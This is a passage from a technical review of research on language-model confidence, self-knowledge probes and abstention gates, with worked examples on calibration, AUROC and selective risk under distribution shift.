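At a selective risk of 5%, Llama3-70B could answer 30.0 percentage points more of the questions with the general predictor than with a threshold on its own "yes" probability. The threshold is a weak baseline, because Llama had not been trained to assess itself and its AUROC was only 0.584. The gain over a predictor trained only on Llama's answers was 10.8 points. Both predictors were versions of Qwen3 8B, so the 10.8 points measure the benefit of training on more records, not of observing from outside.

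The general predictor still needs calibrating for a new kind of question. Trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

### How agreement can hide private information

Xiao and colleagues tested their predictors on whole question sets, where many questions are easy for both models or hard for both. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this kind of test can miss privileged knowledge. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions:

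| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 600 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 |

Suppose also that B's hidden states show exactly whether B will be right, and nothing else. A probe on B's states that predicts A will be right whenever B is right would be correct on 800 questions, with an AUROC of 0.76. If a probe on A's own states also scored 0.76, A would seem to have no privileged knowledge, even though each probe used a private signal. On the 200 questions that only one model gets right, A is wrong whenever B is right, so the probe on B's states has an AUROC of 0.

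Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes read the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model answered. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The researchers trained the probes on all the questions, then tested them separately on those that only one of the two models got right. If they had trained only on those questions, a probe could have predicted one model's correctness from the other's hidden states by detecting when the other was right and predicting the opposite.

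The table shows the AUROC of a probe on a model's own states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states. Each range covers the three models, and each probe uses its best layer. The outside observers included a larger model, Qwen3 32B.

| Questions | Full test set | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.033 to +0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.030 to +0.081 |
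| HotpotQA (facts) | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.042 |
| MATH | −0.010 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (school mathematics) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to −0.090 |

The models' own states had an advantage on factual disagreements but not on mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which is available to any model, while whether a model recalls a fact depends on what that model has stored. On factual questions the advantage was absent in the early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits this explanation.

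The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own states close about 5% of the gap between the best outside states' AUROC and a perfect one. It does not mean a gain of five percentage points in accuracy. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, the advantage was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap. These two figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for the model's own states and 0.50 for the best outside ones. Even using the model's own states, the probe could barely predict which of the disputed questions the model would get right.

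The test on disagreements may also exaggerate the advantage. In the example with A and B, the clue that normally helps the outside probe misleads it on those questions, so part of the measured difference could come from outside probes doing worse than they would with no clue at all. This affects the size of the advantage more than its existence, since the clue can mislead only if each model's states carry something specific to its own success.

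Much of the information the probes use is not private to the model. On factual questions, probes trained on the hidden states produced by just a list of each question's names and nouns kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. Much of the signal may therefore come from the model's familiarity with the people and places in a question.

### How far the two studies agree

On full question sets, the two studies agree that a model's own states give no consistent advantage, and they agree on much of the detail. The models disagree on only about a fifth of factual questions, so an advantage confined to those questions would hardly change the overall average. MMLU mixes factual recall with reasoning, which would dilute the advantage further. Xiao and colleagues' question-only results also include a few small advantages for self-prediction, such as Qwen2.5-72B's.

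Xiao and colleagues' experiments better support the claim that a more capable outside observer usually makes up for lacking privileged knowledge than the broader claim that such knowledge doesn't exist. The results conflict only if we take the experiments to have shown the broader claim. Ashuach and colleagues did not give their probes any answers, so their observers had none to check.

The clinic needs to know how much a model's own states add once a strong observer has read both the question and the answer. Neither study tests exactly that. Tan and colleagues' experiment on self-consistent errors comes closer, and in it, adding the base model's own states to a probe on a much larger model's states barely raised the AUROC.

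Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour more generally is also inconclusive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. It also reports Song and colleagues' finding that models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

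A builder without access to the base model's hidden states probably loses little on most tasks, provided that the outside observer is at least as capable as the base model. Hidden states are more likely to be worth using when the base model is the strongest one available and mostly recalls facts. A builder with access can check by adding a hidden-state probe to the outside observer and measuring the change in AUROC.

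### Whether a frozen language model already assesses itself

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 four-option factual questions to test whether an ordinary language model uses confidence before a builder adds a wrapper. Wrappers would be easier to compare with internal confidence if it did not.

Researchers first recorded each model's confidence when it had to choose one of four answers. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about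 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

This built-in gate performed poorly. Abstaining on more than half the questions raised the accuracy of the remaining answers only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The abstention rate also varied between models, from 27% to 82% of questions. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%.

One experiment tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B by using activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it answers. The steering direction was the average hidden state on 25 questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining, minus the average on 25 where the two probabilities were closer. Adding a multiple of this direction should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence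 to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

Steering clearly changed the decision, but it is less clear whether it did so by changing confidence in the answer. The direction came from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may partly represent willingness to answer. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how confidence led to abstention. But the model picks the most probable option, so moving probability between those options is nearly the same as changing the decision.

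The last experiment gave the models explicit thresholds, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but its earlier confidence still affected its decisions about as much as the instruction did. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although following the instruction literally would have meant answering under any threshold below 80%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

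A model that can reply "I can't tell" has in effect already applied an abstention threshold, which the builder didn't choose and a new prompt might change. A wrapper fitted to the remaining answers depends on that threshold staying the same.

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain without knowing more about its errors than an outside observer. In Gemma, the hidden states just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated output confidence. The researchers found no further information about correctness in those states that helped explain the model's abstentions.

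### Stated confidence and willingness to commit

In the same experiments, a model's stated confidence helped predict its abstentions even after the researchers controlled for its output confidence. This was true of all four models, although stated confidence predicted correctness less well than output confidence did. Kumaran (2026) investigated why in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

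Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the rating predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the rating predicted the choice better than correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Calibrated output confidence predicted both about equally well.

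If stated confidence predicts a model's choice to commit to an answer better than it predicts correctness, that doesn't prove it contains anything besides information about correctness. Suppose stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model commits whenever that estimate exceeds 0.7. Stated confidence would then predict the choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness imperfectly.

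To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that output confidence could account for. In eight tests on models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The argument depends on output confidence capturing most of the available evidence about correctness. That is plausible for these models, but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text. In 15 of 16 tests on reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness.

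Kumaran found a similar pattern in the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B. A probe applied just after the model answered, before any mention of the later choice, could predict that choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01), so shifting a hidden state along one would hardly move it along the other.

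Stated confidence is still somewhat useful for predicting correctness, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. The models also abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Platt scaling can correct the level of stated confidence, but it won't remove the part that reflects willingness to commit to an answer. Requiring both high stated confidence and the model's own decision to answer gives less protection than two independent checks would, because the two overlap.

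### Decodable, used and self-referring signals

The statement that a model "knows" when it is wrong can mean three things, each of which needs a different test. It can mean that someone outside the model can decode correctness from its hidden states, that the model uses a confidence signal in deciding what to do, or that the model represents itself as an agent that is reliable at some things and unreliable at others.

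| Signal | Test | Positive result at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Train a probe on the hidden states | The probe gives wrong diagnoses lower scores than right ones |
| Used | Change the signal and watch the behaviour | The model withholds more diagnoses when its confidence signal is lowered |
| Self-referring | Change the model's ability, keep the questions the same and watch the signal | After training that makes the model worse at recognising allergies, its confidence drops on allergy messages |

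A signal that can be decoded from a model's hidden states may have no effect on its behaviour. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small Qwen model judged validity correctly on 50.0% of trials, while a probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 on the same trials. The paper also reports that the signal carried over to a different model, so it was not private to the Qwen model.

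A probe meant to detect correct answers may also detect the model's own judgement of its answers instead. For example, a model might work out 14 × 14 as 197 and then accept that answer when asked to check it. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected wrong answers that models accepted and right answers that they rejected. Lu then fitted a direction to separate right answers from wrong ones in one subject, either mathematics or films, and tested it on these conflicting cases in the other. For all four models and in both subjects, the direction tended to score the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones, so it tracked the model's verdict rather than the truth. Such conflicts are a selected minority of answers, so a probe like this can still do well on average, but it would miss the errors that the model accepts.

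Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggest that models use this signal. Steering alone would be weaker evidence, because it can make a model respond to a signal that it does not normally use. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), for example, the hidden states of models that interpret video differed when a question lacked necessary information. Steering the models along the direction of that difference made them abstain, but without steering they often failed to do so. The evidence for GPT-4o is stronger on this point, because confidence recorded in one test predicted the model's unaltered behaviour in another.

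Models may also use such signals for other decisions. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two ways to control whether a model reconsidered a proposed answer. Steering the model's internal confidence at the end of the proposal worked more reliably than rewriting the text to sound more or less confident.

None of these experiments shows a signal that refers to the model itself. A thermostat uses its temperature reading to switch on a boiler without estimating how accurate the reading is, and a model could likewise act on a signal that a question is hard without representing anything about itself. The private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found is specific to one model, but it may only reflect whether that model has retrieved a fact.

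In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from several companies whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and looked for self-knowledge in the replies. On factual questions, the replies mostly reflected a shared estimate of each question's difficulty, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

They then compared pairs of models. If the replies reflect each model's own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that says it can't. This happened hardly more often than differences in overall accuracy would predict. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when exactly one model in the pair was a reasoning model. The reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before replying, so their replies reflected that attempt and not prior knowledge of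 their abilities.

The study used only yes-or-no replies, so it can't rule out a signal about the model itself that is in the hidden states but doesn't affect its replies. The newest models it tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later ones may differ. A more direct test would be to make a model worse at one subject and check whether its confidence in that subject falls before it receives any feedback on its errors.

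## Comparing inside and outside confidence under shift

The studies in the previous section mostly tested a probe or an outside observer on the kind of question used to fit it. In use, the questions change, and the signal that ranked the old answers best may not be the best for the new ones. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up features that don't predict errors on other kinds of question. Output confidence needs no fitting, but it often ranks answers less well even before the questions change.

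A fair comparison of inside and outside confidence uses the same base model, labels and shift for both. It reports ranking and calibration separately, because a few new labels can often repair calibration but not a lost ranking. It also compares error rates at the same answer rate. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

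Two gates that had the same answer rate can have different rates after a shift. Suppose the clinic puts one gate on output confidence and another on a probe, and each answers 60% of the old messages. On messages from a new group of patients, with neither gate adjusted, the first answers 70% with a selective risk of 20%, and the second answers 40% with a selective risk of 12%. To find out which signal ranks the new answers better, the clinic has to tighten the first gate until it also answers 40%, then compare the selective risks.

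### Early self-assessment on new tasks

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tests two forms of internal confidence. The first, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own proposed answer. P(True) gave encouraging results on a range of tasks, and the results improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

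The second, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers trained the model to predict it from the question, before proposing an answer. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included relevant source material. The predictions generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where they were poorly calibrated. The study tested whether self-assessment works at all, so it doesn't show how P(IK) would compare with an outside wrapper under the same shift.

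### Code in a new programming language

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs for each problem. Each model then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each of its own programs was correct. Tests showed whether the program worked, and therefore whether the verdict was right.

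The researchers tried to predict when the verdict was right. The output confidence was the probability the model gave to its own verdict. They also trained an ordinary probe on the hidden states, and they tested a method that first looks for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict:

1. Take two programs, A and B, that the model judged correctly.
2. Run the model on A, but replace part of its hidden state with the same part from B.
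3. Adjust which part to replace until the model gives B's verdict while reading A.
4. Train a small probe on that part alone.

The replacement is

h_A + RRᵀ(h_B − h_A),

where h_A and h_B are the two hidden states and the columns of R span a six-dimensional subspace. The probe in step 4 therefore reads six numbers instead of thousands. In a variant, the researchers skipped the probe and measured how reliably a program's six numbers imposed its verdict on 16 other programs.

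To create a shift, they trained each predictor on programs in one of Python, C++ or Java and tested it on programs in another. No programming problem appeared in both training and testing. The table shows the average AUROC for predicting whether the verdict was right.

| Signal | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
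| Hidden-state probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Probe on the causal subspace | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Replacing the causal subspace | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The design of the test guarantees that output confidence appears unaffected by the shift, because this signal needs no training beyond the choice of a temperature and both columns average over the same three languages. The useful comparison is therefore between the signals in the new language. On Qwen, the ordinary probe lost most of its lead over output confidence, while the probe on the causal subspace kept most of its lead. The causal-subspace probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average (95% interval ±0.021). Probes on random six-dimensional subspaces reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result.

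On gpt-oss, the trained predictors still outperformed output confidence, but neither causal method was significantly better than the ordinary probe. In some layers, replacing the subspace changed the verdict almost every time, yet a probe on that subspace did no better than a probe on a random one. Part of the hidden state can therefore control a decision without indicating whether the decision is right. Output confidence was at a disadvantage on this model because gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but in this experiment it had to answer immediately.

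Changing the benchmark hurt the predictors more than changing the language did. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. When Qwen's three predictors were trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, they fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, below output confidence at 0.55. In the other direction, the two causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, about level with output confidence at 0.67, but the ordinary probe reached only 0.52. No predictor of the verdict transferred reliably between benchmarks on either model.

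Predicting whether the program itself works gave different results. Here the output signal is the probability of "Yes", a version of P(True). In a new language, this signal scored 0.76 on Qwen, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary probe and 0.81 for the probe on the causal subspace. On gpt-oss, the ordinary probe fell from 0.86 to 0.69, which erased its lead.

Much of these probes' signal reflects the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen, a probe that read the hidden state before the model had written any code scored 0.89 in a familiar language, the same as a probe with access to the finished program. Among programs for the same problem, no method scored above 0.64 in a new language. A team could use such a signal to decide which problems need testing, but not to pick the best of ten programs for the same problem.

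The study by Campos and colleagues meets the conditions on model, labels and shift, but it reports only AUROC. A builder therefore can't tell whether the probes' probabilities stayed calibrated or how many wrong answers a gate would let through.

### Whether one direction marks correct answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states do not differ between right and wrong answers in the same way everywhere, so a probe may not work on every subject. Their probe, a classifier that uses the hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer, detected errors better than earlier methods but generalised only between tasks that call for similar skills.

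*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different kind of predictor, which reads the hidden states before the model answers and learns to imitate the score that a correctness probe would give after the answer. On factual questions, its AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary probe on the pre-answer states and 0.756 for the probe that sees the answer. The predictor still worked on new question sets from the same domain, such as a third factual benchmark after training on two others, but it did much worse across domains, for example from facts to mathematics.

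In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers on fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far they lay along that direction. The direction for knowledge questions was nearly perpendicular to the one for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe that works on the knowledge questions would then give almost no information about correctness on TruthfulQA.

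An average over fifty questions is noisy, and noise alone pushes two directions towards a right angle. Comparing directions from two separate halves of the same benchmark would show how much of the angle comes from noise. The reported results also differ between versions of the paper. The first version reports that the method chose the right option up to 32 percentage points more often than output probabilities did on knowledge benchmarks, while a later version reports that it did worse than output probabilities on those benchmarks and better only on TruthfulQA.

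Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled knowledge about the subject, which may explain the poor transfer. False answers that draw on such knowledge produce hidden states much like those of true answers, so standard detectors miss them. False answers invented without it produce different hidden states and are easier to detect. A probe fitted on data where most errors are invented would therefore fail on data where most errors draw on recalled knowledge.

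### Confidence trained into the model

A builder who can change the weights can train the model to state its confidence and hope that the habit carries over. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, did this with two reasoning models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each model states one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The first should match the model's success rate p̂ over several attempts at the same question, and the second should match the result c of this attempt, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

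c + f + [1 − (p_before − p̂)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²],

where f is 1 if the reply has the right format. The last two terms are Brier scores turned into rewards.

Training used only mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers then tested the models on GPQA (hard science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong). The table shows results for the confidence stated after the answer. The last column gives the Brier score the trained model would get on each set if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy on that set.

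| Model and questions | ECE before training | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier after | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
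| 30B, mathematics | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Calibration improved on every unfamiliar set, whereas training with a reward for right answers alone raised ECE on all three sets for both models. Some of the improvement didn't require training. For the smaller model on GPQA, ECE fell by more than three-quarters while AUROC stayed the same, so training changed the level of the confidence but not its ranking, and a wrapper with some GPQA labels could have done that. For the larger model on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.597 to 0.857, which no strictly increasing transformation of the old stated confidence could achieve.

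On SimpleQA, both models answered about 5% of the questions correctly and remained far too confident. Always reporting 5% confidence would have given a much better Brier score, but choosing that value requires labels for the new questions.

The choice of target mattered more under shift than on familiar problems. Swapping the two targets, so that the confidence before reasoning had to match the single result, raised ECE on all three unfamiliar sets for both models. On mathematics, the swap slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE.

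Finlay and colleagues compare only methods that rely on stated confidence. Comparing these with a temperature or a probe fitted on the same mathematics problems would have shown how much of the gain depends on changing the model.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

The builder may have no labels, even for the old questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between sampled answers instead. Its method, BASC, samples two answers to each calibration question and records only whether they agree. A single pair is weak evidence about its question, but across many questions with similar scores, the share of pairs that agree estimates how often the model gives the same answer twice. Isotonic regression then maps the score to that share. After calibration, the model answers each new question only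 once.

The reported confidence C is then calibrated to agreement, and its calibration for correctness depends on a second gap:

|P(right | C) − C| ≤ |P(agree | C) − C| + |P(right | C) − P(agree | C)|.

Suppose the clinic's answers scored 0.9 match a second sample 85% of the time but are right 70% of the time. BASC would give them a confidence of about 0.85, and the clinic could not detect the 15-percentage-point error from unlabelled messages, however many it had.

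Zollo and colleagues applied the same procedure to an outside and an inside signal, using agreement instead of labels for both. The outside version starts from token probabilities, and the inside version trains a score on the model's hidden states. They tested both on nine reasoning models under three kinds of shift: between groups of languages, between two sets of mathematics problems, and among three sets of general questions. Each cell gives ECE, then the Brier score.

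| Confidence | New languages | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.135, 0.169 | 0.101, 0.127 | 0.290, 0.315 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.081, 0.153 | 0.140, 0.153 | 0.180, 0.257 |
| BASC on hidden states | 0.076, 0.139 | 0.095, 0.126 | 0.157, 0.244 |
| Agreement with 100 samples in use | 0.045, 0.079 | 0.035, 0.066 | 0.141, 0.184 |

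The version that uses hidden states did better under every kind of shift. The version that uses token probabilities had the lower ECE on familiar questions (0.069 against 0.083), so a builder who tested only on those would have chosen the version that does worse under shift. On a new mathematics set, correcting the token probabilities was worse than leaving them alone, and some fitted temperatures were similarly worse than no correction on clouded satellite images. For new languages, the two versions had almost the same ECE but different Brier scores, which suggests that the hidden states mainly improved the ranking. AUROC would show whether they did, but the summary of results under shift doesn't include it.

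The advantage may not depend on access to the model's own hidden states. On familiar questions, a third version that used a small outside model, Gemma 3 4B, to read the question and answer had an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.708 for the version that used the base model's own states. This fits the earlier finding that privileged information adds little on average. Testing the third version under shift would be especially useful to builders who can't access their model's hidden states.

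Sampling 100 answers to each new question worked better than every single-answer method in the table. It adapts to a shift because it measures agreement among the answers to the new question, but it requires too much computation for most systems.

### Abstention inside the model or outside it

In abstention training, the model learns when to say "I don't know" along with how to answer. One such method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an outside threshold on the same starting model. They set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions, and split the selective risk at answer rate c into parts:

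r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) G_dis.

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate without abstention. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of answers released. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were wrong before training.

Suppose the clinic's model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 messages, and a threshold withholds 200 answers, 140 of them wrong. The other 800 contain 160 errors, for a risk of 20%. The formula gives the same result: 0.375 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.20. If an abstention-trained model withholds the same 200 answers but makes 24 fewer errors on the rest, its risk is 136/800, or 17%, even though it is no better at deciding when to abstain.

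Across nine combinations of model and factual question set, 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL withheld had been wrong to begin with. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on the answer's log-probability. An outside gate using semantic entropy therefore matched TruthRL at recognising errors. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%. A frozen predictor can't improve its answers in this way.

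TAPS trains a model only to answer accurately and then adds an outside gate. In the version behind the main results, the gate reads a probe on the hidden states, so it decides outside the model using a signal from inside. At matched answer rates, TAPS's selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TAPS did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its selective risk was 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention-training methods. TAPS also lets the builder change the answer rate by moving a threshold, whereas TruthRL's answer rate hardly changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

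Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, and the probe kept its performance only because the researchers refitted it on the new weights. A builder who updates the base model should expect to refit the probe too. The paper's stated findings include no results under distribution shift, so these methods could rank differently on unfamiliar questions.

### Moving an outside threshold to new questions

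*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a gate on unfamiliar questions. The prompt included the scoring rule: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. A model that follows the rule answers only when its chance of being right is above t. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The models' own abstention decisions depended mostly on the prompt's wording. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a t of 0.75. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. An outside threshold instead released an answer only if the model's P(True), recalibrated by isotonic regression, was above t. The table shows the outside threshold's average score minus the average score of the models' own decisions with the added line.

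| Labels used for recalibration | Questions answered | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and PopQA | TriviaQA and PopQA | +0.067 | +0.004 (unclear) |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | −0.024 (unclear) | −0.071 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | +0.104 | no clear difference |

With labels from TriviaQA, the gate answered 29% of PopQA questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than a system that always abstains. With labels from PopQA, it was too cautious on TriviaQA questions, which did little harm. A builder who tests a wrapper in only one direction of a shift could easily miss the direction that does harm.

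These systems answered different shares of the questions, so their scores reflect both ranking and calibration. On familiar questions at matched answer rates, Moon found no clear difference in accuracy between P(True) and the models' own choices. The gate may therefore have failed on PopQA mostly because its confidence was too high or too low overall, which labels from PopQA could correct.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to a stated threshold, using values of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. Training on four thresholds fixed the order of the answer rates, but the extra line still undid the abstention. Raising an outside threshold on a fixed set of scores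 never releases more answers, so an outside threshold can't get that order wrong. A Qwen model trained in the same way did better at an unseen threshold, so the failure at 0.3 may be specific to OLMo.

### Running the full comparison

Judged by their main results, none of the five comparisons below meets every condition.

| Study | What it compares | Shift | Matched answer rate | Ranking and calibration |
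|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | output confidence and hidden states, same model and labels | programming language, benchmark | no | ranking only |
| Finlay and colleagues | several kinds of trained stated confidence | subject | no | both |
| Zollo and colleagues | token probabilities and hidden states, same model, no labels | language, question set | not under shift | ECE and Brier score |
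| Zhang and colleagues | abstention training and outside gates, same starting model | none in the stated findings | yes | selective risk |
| Moon | prompted abstention and an outside threshold, same model | question set | not under shift | one overall score |

A clinic with access to its model's hidden states could run the missing test itself. It would fit a temperature and a probe on the same old messages, collect 400 labelled messages from the new conditions, and measure AUROC and calibration for both signals. It would then set each signal's threshold so that the model answers the same number of new messages with either one.

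Suppose each gate answers 200 of the 400, with 20 errors for the probe and 30 for output confidence. A difference between 10% and 15% could easily be chance if these were separate samples, but the gates may release many of the same answers, which don't affect the difference in errors. If 160 answers are shared and 14 of them are wrong, the gates differ only in their other 40 answers each, with 6 errors for the probe and 16 for output confidence. That difference, 15% against 40%, is about 2.6 standard errors, so the clinic would have good evidence that the probe ranks the new answers better.
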